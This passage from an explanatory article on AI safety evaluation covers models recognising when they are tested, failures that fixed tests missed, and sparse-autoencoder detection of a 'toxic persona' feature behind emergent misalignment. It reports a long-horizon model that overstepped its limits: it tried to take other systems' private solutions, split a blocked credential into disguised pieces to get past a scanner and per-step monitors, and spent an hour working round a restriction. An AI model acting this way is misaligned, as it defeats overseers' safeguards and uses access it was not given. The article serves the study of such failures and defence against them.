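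Those percentages show only a correlation, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the right objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that evaluation awareness can distort a result in either direction, so engineers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. The comparison with real use is weaker evidence, because the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

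More realistic tests help for a while, but Infobae reports that OpenAI's newer models detect inconsistencies in simulated tools more easily, so a new generation may recognise tests that the previous one did not. Figures for test awareness that are based on written reasoning also omit cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

### Traits that nobody thought to test

Tests miss other behaviour because nobody expected it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests missed several failures that employees later saw when they used the model.

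In one case, the model was supposed to solve a problem but noticed that other systems had submitted successful, private solutions, and it tried to get them. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. Each step might have looked acceptable to a monitor that judged steps separately.

In another case, the model spent an hour looking for a way round a restriction so that it could post its results on a public website. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A ten-minute test of the new model could easily have missed this behaviour, because it depended on how long the model kept trying.

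OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every possible behaviour. The new tests should detect the same failures in later models, but they could be written only after someone had seen those failures.

### Persona features as an early signal

Looking inside the model might reveal an unplanned trait before it shows up in behaviour. The best evidence for this comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which OpenAI researchers studied a side effect of fine-tuning. When they trained a model to give bad answers in a narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A developer who tested only the narrow area would miss this effect, called *emergent misalignment*.

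To find out what had changed, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. For any piece of text, nearly all the f's are zero. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can be trained without choosing the concepts beforehand. People then work out what each feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

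The comparison went like this:

1. The researchers gave the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning.
2. For each feature, they calculated how much its average activity had changed.
3. They ranked the features by the size of the increase.
4. They tested the top ones by adding them to the activity of the original model, or removing them from the fine-tuned one, and checking whether its answers became more or less malicious.

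Several of the features seemed to represent kinds of character, or *personas*. The one with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better, which is evidence that the feature helps cause misalignment.

The researchers then mixed different amounts of correct and incorrect data. In some cases, the toxic persona feature inside the model became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, while their main behavioural tests still showed 0% misalignment.

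But it moved earlier in the sense of less bad data, not less training time. Each mixture produced a separate model, so an engineer can't use the result to predict how many training steps of warning to expect. The result also doesn't show that every model with a slightly more active feature would have become misaligned with further training. As with the grokking detectors, one would need to know how often such warnings are false.

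The researchers also identified the feature using models that were already misaligned. They can now monitor it in later runs of the same model, but a new model would need its own sparse autoencoder and a search for the equivalent feature. Other kinds of unplanned traits might involve features that nobody has learned to interpret.

Even so, such a warning could be very useful, because fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to bring a misaligned model back to normal.

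Outside researchers may soon try similar methods on OpenAI's own training runs. In November 2026, the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors' access can include checkpoints and training data, which would let them test whether a feature like the toxic persona gives a useful warning in a real run.
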